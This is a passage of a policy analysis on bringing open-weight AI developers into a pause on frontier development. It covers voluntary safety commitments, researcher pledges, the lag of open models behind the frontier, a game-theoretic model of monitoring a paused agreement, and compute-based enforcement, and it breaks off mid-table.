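Open-weight developers have already signed one agreement that includes a promise to stop. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds (quoted in Sloan, 2024, *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'*). Unlike a conditional pause, this promise does not depend on what rivals do. It also has no legal force,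 and each company sets its own thresholds.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 20 signatories. Twelve have published a framework, and IBM and Samsung have published something narrower. The other six had published nothing when METR compiled the list: Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Inflection. All but Inflection are known for open-weight models. The deadline for publishing a framework was the Paris summit of February 2025, but Z.ai and Mistral still hadn't published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

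Meta, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft also publish weights, and all four have published frameworks, so releasing open weights doesn't seem to prevent a developer from keeping its promises. Membership of an industry body may explain more. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on an earlier set of pledges, and the six highest scorers, all with at least 66%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. None of the five open-weight developers that missed the Seoul deadline was among them. The Forum publishes technical guidance on meeting such commitments, but its members are also mostly very large companies that can spare staff to write policies, so membership may not fully explain their scores.

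Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI but not Moonshot, were the first to sign a separate set of commitments, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release and take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". Singer (2025) observes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the Seoul text has no such line on open source. But the Seoul text does have red lines, which the Chinese text lacks, so a company could honour every Chinese commitment without ever having to stop anything.

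The commitments do carry some official weight. A think tank under China's industry ministry leads the alliance's work, and Singer notes that the alliance's earlier pledges foreshadowed regulation. In July 2025 the same think tank presented an expanded version on behalf of a government-backed network of Chinese safety institutions. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), as this version is called, adds promises on international cooperation and on preventing misuse of advanced models. The think tank plans to follow up through disclosure and testing.

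Accounts conflict on which companies accepted the new version. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent. A reader replied that the text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet had the chance to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had already disclosed how they carried out the first version. Zhang and colleagues count five new companies as signatories of the update, which is hard to reconcile with the reader's first claim. Even if the reader is right about the disclosures, a company's report on its own safety measures falls far short of proving that it has stopped training.

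In 2026 many open-weight developers signed an open letter that contains no promise about their own conduct. Twenty-five organisations, including Meta, Mistral, Arcee and Reflection, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July, four days after reports that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", fund computing power for startups and researchers, and distinguish legal distillation from theft. By August the list of signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had grown to more than 250, including OpenAI, Google, EleutherAI, Nous Research and Prime Intellect, which also works on decentralized training.

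| Developer | Seoul commitments (2024) | Chinese commitments (December 2024) | Open-weights letter (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Signed; no framework by June 2026 | Signed | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | Signed | No |
| Moonshot | No | Not among the first 17 | No |
| Mistral | Signed; no framework by June 2026 | Not applicable | July |
| Reflection, Arcee | No | Not applicable | July |
| EleutherAI, Nous Research | No | Not applicable | By August |
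| Ai2, the Apertus institutions, Covenant AI | No | Not applicable | No |

The letter doesn't require its signatories to do anything, but it bears on the first two tests. Organisations that work with volunteers and distributed machines signed a common text within weeks, so finding a signatory is not the main obstacle. The signatories also concede that their authority is limited, since released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Signing doesn't necessarily mean opposing a pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are on the longer list of signatories, and their leaders supported Amodei's September plan for pacing.

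### Pledges by individual researchers

If no institution exists or is willing to sign, perhaps individual researchers could. Under a proposal from May 2026, researchers would pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months, with the pledge taking effect only after enough of their peers at every frontier laboratory had made it too. The idea borrows from synthetic biologists who agreed to avoid "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

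The scheme would start with a survey of what conditions researchers would accept. A website would then collect pledges and publish a running count for each laboratory without naming it. Once the counts passed the threshold, those who had signed could take leave, refuse to work or switch to safety research. The suggested laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but not Moonshot or Z.ai, whose models were among the strongest open-weight releases of the summer.

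Adding them would extend the pledge to more of the field but make it less likely to take effect. Suppose each laboratory had a 70% chance of reaching its threshold, independently of the others. All seven would reach it about 8% of the time, and all nine about 4%. The chances wouldn't be independent, because high counts at other laboratories would encourage people to sign, but a single reluctant laboratory could still keep the pledge from taking effect.

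Researchers who pledged could lose their jobs, and foreign staff in the United States on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China might face consequences beyond losing a job. The website would have to confirm that each person worked at a laboratory without exposing them to their employer, and nobody has found a risk-free way to do that. People who changed jobs would need to withdraw their pledges to keep the counts accurate.

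Researchers' pledges to stop work could partly substitute for a company's signature. If half of DeepSeek's researchers stopped work, its progress would slow whether or not its management agreed. But DeepSeek would still have its chips, code and weights, and it could hire replacements or publish what it already had. A walkout would also slow the company less as AI systems took over more of the research. The pledges are most useful as pressure on managers to sign something themselves.

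Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. According to the Future of Life Institute, no one from the leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it. Zhang has the authority to stop Z.ai's work, but signing as an individual did not commit the company to stop.

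A contributor to a volunteer network such as Templar owns the machines and can fully keep a personal promise to stop by switching them off, which no employee of DeepSeek can do with DeepSeek's data centre. But the network has no fixed list of members. "Half of the researchers at each laboratory" is a meaningful threshold because a laboratory has a payroll. In a network that anyone may join, half of the contributors today may be a quarter next week. One person could also register several times, either to help meet the threshold or to block it. Others can learn from individual pledges which contributors have stopped, but not whether the network as a whole has.

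### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists once paused a promising line of research across many independent laboratories. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. No breach came to light over the next seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments.

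Berg's group had no authority over anyone else's laboratory, so by the second test it could promise only its own restraint. That was enough for several reasons. The signatories included leaders of the field, who were giving up experiments they were among the best placed to do. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments. The group asked for little, since most molecular biology could continue, and it called for a meeting to revisit the matter. Few laboratories had the skills or materials for the experiments. Stanley Cohen, another signatory, had developed a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, that others wanted for this work, and he asked recipients not to pass it on or use it for the hazardous experiments.

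Scientists also had a financial reason to observe the moratorium. The US National Institutes of Health paid for much of the research, and scientists could expect it to make the recommendations a condition of its grants, which it did in 1976. There was also hardly any industry to compete with. Restraint became harder once the work could be profitable. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid before the NIH had certified it. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

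Like the biologists of 1974, universities and non-profits that build open models depend on grants and care what their colleagues think. They also depend on shared supercomputers. If the leading researchers at Ai2, EleutherAI and the Apertus institutions published a letter asking others to postpone one clearly defined kind of training run until a meeting a few months later, their peers could plausibly comply. The letter would have much less influence on Moonshot, which has investors to satisfy, or on an anonymous contributor earning tokens.

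Scientists' need to publish also helped the moratorium, but a similar need would only partly help a pause on open-weight models. A biologist gained little from a forbidden experiment without publishing it, and publishing would have exposed the breach. An open-weight developer who wants recognition or users must also reveal the model eventually, whereas a closed company can profit from using a secret model internally. But after publishing a paper about a forbidden experiment, scientists could still destroy the bacteria, which remained in their laboratory. When an open-weight developer reveals a breach by publishing the weights, anyone else may already have a copy.

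## How far open models trail, and what a pause does to the gap

Some open-weight developers would stay out of a pause, and others might join it and cheat. The leaders' main worry in both cases is that such a developer catches up and then overtakes them. How long that takes depends on how far behind the developer starts and how fast it advances during the pause. Several groups measured the starting gap in 2026, but the speed is much harder to estimate because the frontier has never stopped advancing.

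### The lag in general capability

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines AI models' results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months, or about 7 points. In a May 2026 update, it put the average for that year at four months, or 8 points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

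Epoch AI's four-month figure is the average of the daily lags from 1 January to 28 May. Each day's lag is the time since the world's best model was last not significantly better than that day's highest-scoring open-weight model. Epoch AI judged significance by resampling its benchmark results many times and recalculating every score each time. An open model counted as having caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

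This rule is lenient towards open models, since one that loses 94 comparisons out of 100 still counts as level. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on its release in November 2025, so by the stricter rule K2.6 was at least five months behind on its first day. By the looser rule it could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro and some later models, because the margin of error on its score runs from 148 to 159.

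The four-month lag is also hard to reconcile with the 8-point gap. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12). The October figures are further apart, since 7 points would take six months, twice the reported lag. Much of the discrepancy in the May figures probably comes from the looser rule, which shortens the lag in months but not the gap in points. The stricter rule gives a lag of six months, which is close to seven. For a pause, the gap in points is the better guide, because a follower has to reach the frozen frontier, not just get within the margin of error.

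Converting points to months also requires a rate of progress, and that rate changes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro 159 points in April 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 in November. If the two scores are comparable, the frontier gained about 15 points in six and a half months, roughly twice the earlier trend, and 8 points would equal less than four months of progress. The scores may not be quite comparable, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds data. Its score for the original Kimi K2 rose from 134.8 in the October study to 140.6 in the May study.

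Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a simpler rule and a different scale, the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Raschka counted back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Lag on that day | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
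|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days | |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days | 177 days |

On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on this index with 337 points, and Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 in 29 days, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Someone planning a pause would therefore measure a different starting gap depending on whether the last open release was yesterday or two months ago. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over many days.

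The lag also includes any time a developer holds back its weights. Moonshot presented K3.1 Pro on 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights (Schock 2026, *Aufholjagd*). At its presentation, the model was only 52 days behind by Raschka's measure. This shorter lag is the relevant one if the worry is that Moonshot itself might keep developing models during a pause.

On another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, against 44 for Kimi K3 and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked just above it. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), because closed companies had released stronger models.

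All of these figures leave out models that nobody outside a company can test. Epoch AI warns that the leading closed companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons, so its estimate probably understates the gap. If a company paused while holding an unreleased model, its followers would have more catching up to do than the indexes imply. Its rivals would also have to rely on the company's own account of where it had stopped.

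### Cyber skills and private tests

If a pause starts when a model shows a particular dangerous capability, the relevant lag is the one in that capability, which can differ from the general lag. Hacking is the best-studied of these capabilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly tests models on it, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025.

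The lower number comes from 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that usually need ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as the best closed models of February. The higher number comes from simulated computer networks, where the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI trusts the network result less because it tested the models on fewer networks than tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the open models to perform at their best, so it may slightly underestimate them.

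Three months later, in October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's separate index of cyber capability. GLM-5.3 is newer than GLM-5.2, so the longer lag probably doesn't mean that open models had become worse at hacking. AISI had noted that closed models made one of their largest jumps ever in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that its own result did not predict whether open models would match that jump. The longer lag is consistent with open models not having caught up yet, although the difference between the tests could also explain it.

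A model several months behind can still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

Open models also trail by more on tests whose questions stay secret. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, covering models up to about DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, measured how long after a closed model first passed a given score an open-weight model did the same. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 passed several scores 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview passed them in September 2024. The typical gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. One plausible reason, which Epoch AI mentions, is that open-weight developers tune their models harder to the public tests.

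The lag measured on private benchmarks may be somewhat too long. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, and a faulty installation can lower the scores. The makers of closed models have also had some exposure to questions from a few supposedly private benchmarks. Still, the longer lag may well be closer to the truth for practical work, because customers' problems, like private test questions, are ones the developer has not seen.

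Whether the gap is shrinking depends on how one measures it. The same analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how long open models took to match the first closed model in each of three eras of language models (early scaling, reasoning and agents). Each era began when a closed company made an advance that others then copied, and the time open models took to catch up halved with each new era.

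These findings can both be true. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open developers take to match a fixed target, the model that opened the era. By the time an open developer matches it, the closed companies have usually built better models, and the gap to their newest ones may be as wide as before. A pause would hold the whole frontier fixed, so this measure is more relevant to a pause than to ordinary competition.

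### Company, university and decentralized models

These lags are for models made by companies, because each study tracks the best open-weight models at a given time, and in 2026 those came from firms such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Even among companies, the lags differ widely. By Raschka's measure, Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

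It is harder to estimate how far universities and non-profit groups trail. Epoch AI's data includes GLM-4.6, a partly academic model that it credits to Z.ai and Tsinghua University. On its release in September 2025, GLM-4.6 scored 141.4, slightly below the 142.8 of OpenAI's o1, which was then more than nine months old. The Apertus institutions and Ai2 are probably further behind, because they train their models without a commercial laboratory like Z.ai.

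Covenant-72B, a model produced by decentralized training, was roughly three years behind the frontier, and possibly more, when it came out in 2026. It roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which Epoch AI gives an ECI score of 113. GPT-4, from March 2023, already scored 126. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159, which is 46 points above Llama 2 70B, or more than three years of progress at the trend of 14 points a year.

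But that is the lag for a group that trains its own model from scratch. The same group could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and start about three months behind, though few volunteers have the hardware to train such a large model further. Individuals can usually run only small models at home, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

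A decentralized group's distance from the frontier therefore depends mostly on what companies publish. If every company withheld its new weights during a pause, the group would have only the best model already public and its own slow progress. If one strong company kept publishing, the group would never be much further behind the frontier than that company, even if it made little progress of its own.

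### Chasing a frontier that has stopped

If all the leading developers stop on the same day, a follower that is *g* months behind would catch up in *g* months at the frontier's old pace, or in *g* ÷ *r* months at a fraction *r* of that pace. For example, a follower that is four months behind and moves at half the old pace would catch up in eight months.

| Starting lag | *r* = ¼ | *r* = ½ | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1½ |
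|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro in December) | 12 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 months (ECI average, looser rule) | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 7 months (8 ECI points at the trend) | 28 | 14 | 7 | 4.7 |
| 9 months (private benchmarks) | 36 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| 36 months (Covenant-72B) | 144 | 72 | 36 | 24 |

The disagreement about how to measure the lag matters because it affects whether the best open developers would catch up during a pause. If they progressed at half their old pace, they would need 14 months to close a seven-month lag, but only eight months to close a four-month one. A one-year pause would therefore end before they caught up in the first case, and four months after they caught up in the second. A group that trains from scratch, like Covenant AI, would stay behind throughout a pause of a year or two unless it sped up enormously or started from someone else's weights.

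There are good reasons to expect *r* to fall once the leaders stop. One is that followers would gradually gain less from distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation from Anthropic's Claude models probably explains part of Kimi K3's performance, but far from all of it. A pause on development would not end distillation immediately, because the leaders would presumably keep selling access to their existing models. But there would be no new, stronger models to distill from, and followers would gain less from the existing ones as they caught up.

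Followers also copy methods. Cloutier and colleagues describe how other laboratories identify a leader's key advance, work out how it was done and build it into their own models. If the leaders stop research as well as training, they will produce no new advances to copy, but followers can still work through the ones they have not yet copied. This could take a while if the pause begins just after a big advance, such as the one in April 2026. Followers would then slow down later than if it began after a quiet period.

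Other effects would push *r* up. The follower keeps acquiring chips, so it can run larger and more frequent experiments. It can also use AI models in its research, including the leaders' models if they remain on sale, and its own models become more useful for this as they improve. Customers who want something newer than the frozen models may take their business to the follower, and researchers who are bored at a paused company may leave to join it.

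Copying helps a follower most when it is far behind, so it would probably keep close to its old pace at the start of a pause and slow down as it ran out of things to copy. It might then speed up again as its computing power accumulated, depending on how much research it could do by itself.

### Gan's model of a paused leader

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model in which the follower's speed changes in this way. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides the follower's progress into its own research, at speed *a*, and "diffusion" of knowledge from the leader, which closes a share δ of the gap each month. If *G* is the current gap, the follower's speed is

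*a* + δ*G*.

When the leader stops, the follower's speed falls as the gap closes. If *a* stays constant and the gap starts at *G*₀, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*₀ ÷ *a*) ÷ δ months.

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, measured in months of progress at the old pace, and was matching the leader's speed by making one month of progress per month. If 80% of that progress came from diffusion, then *a* = 0.2 and δ = 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 0.13. When the leader has stopped and half the gap has closed, diffusion has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4 and the follower moves at 0.6 of its old speed. Near the end it has only its own research left and moves at 0.2. It takes 12 months to close the six-month gap, so *r* averages one half.

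If diffusion accounts for 80% of their progress, open-weight developers take about twice their starting lag to catch up, or 8 months for a lag of four and 14 for a lag of seven. If it accounts for only 40%, they take about 5 and 9 months. Nobody has measured this share. Gan's main version uses 81%, the value needed for a six-month lag to produce a twelve-month catch-up time. The six- and twelve-month figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about a future race between two countries.

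The same equation applies to a leader that slows down without stopping, which is closer to what the companies mean by pacing. The follower never overtakes if the leader moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. In the example above, if the leader slowed to half its old pace, its six-month lead would shrink towards 2¼ months but no further. If it slowed to a tenth, it would eventually lose the lead.

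In Gan's full model, the follower's own research speeds up over time. Computing power doubles every six months, but research speed increases less than proportionally, so research capacity takes a year to double. Research also becomes ten times faster, for the same computing power, as the follower advances from a model that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that the leader, at full speed, would make the same advance in 18 months.

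In the agreement that Gan studies, both countries pause, so the gap between them stays the same, but both keep accumulating chips. If the follower starts a secret programme on the first day of the pause, it reaches the leader's frozen level in 12 months. If it starts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. So the longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice a breach and restart its own programme.

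Gan then asks when the two countries would still want the agreement. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p*, and complying is at least as good once *p* reaches about 32%. That threshold is surprisingly low, but it becomes harder to meet as the pause goes on, because inspectors have less time to detect cheating before the follower catches up. With half the time, they need twice as many inspections for the same chance of detection.

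If inspectors detect an active secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of detecting it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To prevent cheating, this chance must reach 32%, so *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 0.056. The countries therefore need a detection window of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that at month 18.9, and from then on the necessary monitoring costs each country more than it gains from the agreement.

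The date depends heavily on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the countries would never agree. The date moves forward to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a discovery, or if computing power doubles every three months. If the agreement also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable, and the agreement can last until month 25.5.

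The result also depends on how much a temporary lead matters. In Gan's main case, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader. But even if the leader waits the full three years before restarting, it reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because it has much more research capacity. A leader that cared only about finishing first could therefore tolerate the breach, so the game makes sense only if being ahead for a while is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country can use the stronger model before its rival has one.

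Restarting might also be too dangerous. Gan's game uses milder risks than the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race has about an 80% chance of leading to catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that discovered a breach early in the pause would rather keep waiting than race, and the follower would know it. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4.

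### Many small followers

Gan treats the follower as one country with one research programme. It can accept inspections, shares the gains from cooperation and pays for monitoring. Open-weight developers that stay outside a pause do none of these things, and there are many of them.

At the start of the pause in Gan's model, the cheapest monitoring that deters the follower costs each country about 0.86, out of a gain of 1.5. If monitoring a second, independent follower cost the leader the same amount, the total of 1.72 would exceed the gain. Watching a small developer should cost less than inspecting a country's data centres, but the leaders could monitor a hundred of them only if each cost very little. Deterrence also requires that a developer lose something when caught. In the model, a country that cheats loses the benefits of cooperation because its rival resumes development. An anonymous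 contributor to a volunteer network might welcome that outcome, because the frontier companies would again be producing new models to copy.

Diffusion among open-weight developers also differs from the model, in which knowledge flows only from the leader to the follower. When an open-weight developer publishes a strong model, everyone else can start from it the same day. Suppose ten developers are between three and twelve months behind when the frontier stops. If the closest one reaches the frontier after six months and publishes its weights, the other nine can have a model at that level immediately, so their own lags would hardly matter. The leaders would need to know when the fastest of the ten would reach the frontier and whether it would publish.

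Gan's main case may be too reassuring about Moonshot, the fastest developer. It assumes a follower that does only as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power, and Moonshot may well rely less on others' discoveries than this follower does. The time available shrinks quickly when Gan models followers that rely less on the leader. If diffusion supplies 41% of the initial progress, the follower catches up in 7.6 months, and the agreement can last only until month 2.5. If the follower keeps pace entirely through its own research, it catches up in six months, and no agreement is possible at the assumed cost of monitoring.

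Small and decentralized developers, such as volunteer networks, have very little computing power. Once they had copied what they could, their own research would close the rest of the gap far more slowly than a country's would. They would remain behind for a long time if nobody else published a stronger model.

### Breakout time

Gan asks how long a follower needs to reach the leader. A September 2026 proposal is instead based on how long anyone would need to reach dangerous capabilities, including fully autonomous self-improvement and the ability to carry out attacks with biological weapons. It borrows the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Governments would set the permitted level of AI capability so low that a skilled and well-funded team starting from that level would need two to three years to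 reach dangerous capabilities.

The target breakout time of three years is longer than Iran's because AI progress is harder to predict. Enriching the second half of the uranium for a bomb takes no less effort than enriching the first half, but better AI models speed up the development of their successors, so the last part of an AI breakout could go quickly. If the actual breakout time turned out to be only one year, slow-moving governments would still have about the minimum time they need to react.

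In one respect, this approach tolerates open-weight models better than Gan's does. In Gan's game, the leader loses something as soon as a follower catches up. Here, if the permitted capability level is far enough below the dangerous one, it matters little if Moonshot, or volunteers using its weights, reach it too. The parties only have to prevent everyone from going much further.

It is also far more demanding, because today's models may already be too close to full self-improvement, which the proposal estimates is one to two years away at the current pace. To restore a breakout time of two to three years, the leading companies might have to delete some of their best models, including GPT-6. Deletion helps only down to the level of the best open-weight model, because nobody can delete every copy of it.

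Suppose the frontier is 18 months of full-speed progress away from danger, and the best open-weight model is seven months behind the frontier. Deleting every closed model above that level would raise the breakout time from 18 months to 25. Raising it to three years would also require slowing anyone who broke the rules to about 70% of full speed (25 ÷ 36), most likely by limiting how many chips they could get. Without any deletions, they would have to be slowed to half of full speed.

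Under the proposal, the authority in charge could adjust both the permitted level and the limit on chips. If someone published a more efficient training method, the authority could lower the permitted level and order the deletion of models above it. If someone published an open-weight model above the permitted level, lowering the level would no longer work, so the authority would reduce the number of chips each organisation may hold. Everyone who had complied with the pause would then face a tighter limit because of another developer's release.

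## Enforcement through chips, cloud providers and data centres

Developers that refuse to join a pause still need chips. Most rent them from a cloud company or buy them from one of a few manufacturers, and those suppliers could deny these developers chips without their consent. This would probably require a law, because antitrust law makes a joint refusal risky and neither Microsoft nor Amazon, which run two of the largest clouds, signed the White House Accord.

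### From a customer's order to a refusal

Suppose a law banned training runs above a certain size during a pause, and a developer that opposed the pause tried to rent 2,000 chips from a cloud company for three months. The company would have to do four things.

1. *Identify the customer.* It checks who is ordering, who owns the customer and where the customer is based, much as a bank does before it opens an account.
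2. *Estimate the size of the job.* It multiplies the number of chips by their useful speed and by the rental time. If the customer discloses its plans, there is a second method: training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters in use × the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data.
3. *Compare the estimate with the compute threshold.* It adds any computing that the customer has already spent on the same model.
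4. *Report or refuse.* Above the threshold, it tells the regulator or turns down the order.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose customer checks of this kind as part of a "Compute Pause Button". They would add a worldwide chip registry, which would help because each cloud company sees only what a customer rents from it. They would also build limits into the hardware, such as a cap on the operations a chip may perform, but they concede that the hardware measures are not ready to use.

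The estimate is the weakest step, because the same chips can do very different amounts of useful work. In August 2026 the non-profit Open Athena began training an open model with 535 billion parameters. According to the *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), the model uses 23 billion parameters at a time and is due to train on 18 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports a planned total of 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on 11 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each. A cloud company that knew only the hardware, and assumed that the chips ran at 40% of their top speed for 90 days, would have estimated about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It could ask the customer for the real plans, but someone would then have to check that they were true.

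### Which duties are law

Two laws in force use compute thresholds to impose duties on developers. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports above 10²⁶ FLOP, with penalties of up to $1 million. Neither law orders anyone to stop training or requires cloud companies to check their customers. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order also required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government.

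Customer checks have made less progress. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large models. The rule was still not final when the executive order ended a year later. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down those customers' workloads. Chinese cloud companies routinely verify their customers under the country's real-name rules, but China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and contain no compute threshold.

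US export controls, which restrict sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, are the nearest thing to a legal duty to refuse. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the controls affect harmless uses as well as the military ones they are meant to stop. They restrict customers mainly by country and hardly at all by what those customers plan to train. An American developer could therefore keep buying chips while ignoring a pause, and a Chinese developer might be unable to buy them even if it complied.

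### What it takes to train Kimi K2.5

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic usually taken as the standard. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that 4 × 10¹⁴ of these are useful. Then

5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.45 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 4 million chip-hours.

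Ninety days have 2,160 hours, so the job needs about 1,900 chips for 90 days.

Macrocosmos AI estimates that eight B200 chips cost $50 an hour, or $6.25 each. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the same capacity costs roughly $2.75 per H100-hour, and the whole run would cost about $11 million. Rents vary widely, and each extra dollar per H100-hour adds $4 million to the total.

This covers one successful run. It leaves out failed runs, earlier small experiments, any computing used to generate training data, and any later training. Moonshot therefore used more computing in total, perhaps several times more. But developers who train in 8-bit arithmetic can get up to twice as many operations from each chip, so they would need fewer chips.

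The table applies the same arithmetic to the legal thresholds and to three thresholds proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that wants AI development halted. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from Epoch AI, which labels both speculative.

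| Threshold or model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: monitoring starts | 10²² | 3 | $19,000 |
| Draft treaty: limit on further training of existing models | 10²³ | 32 | $190,000 |
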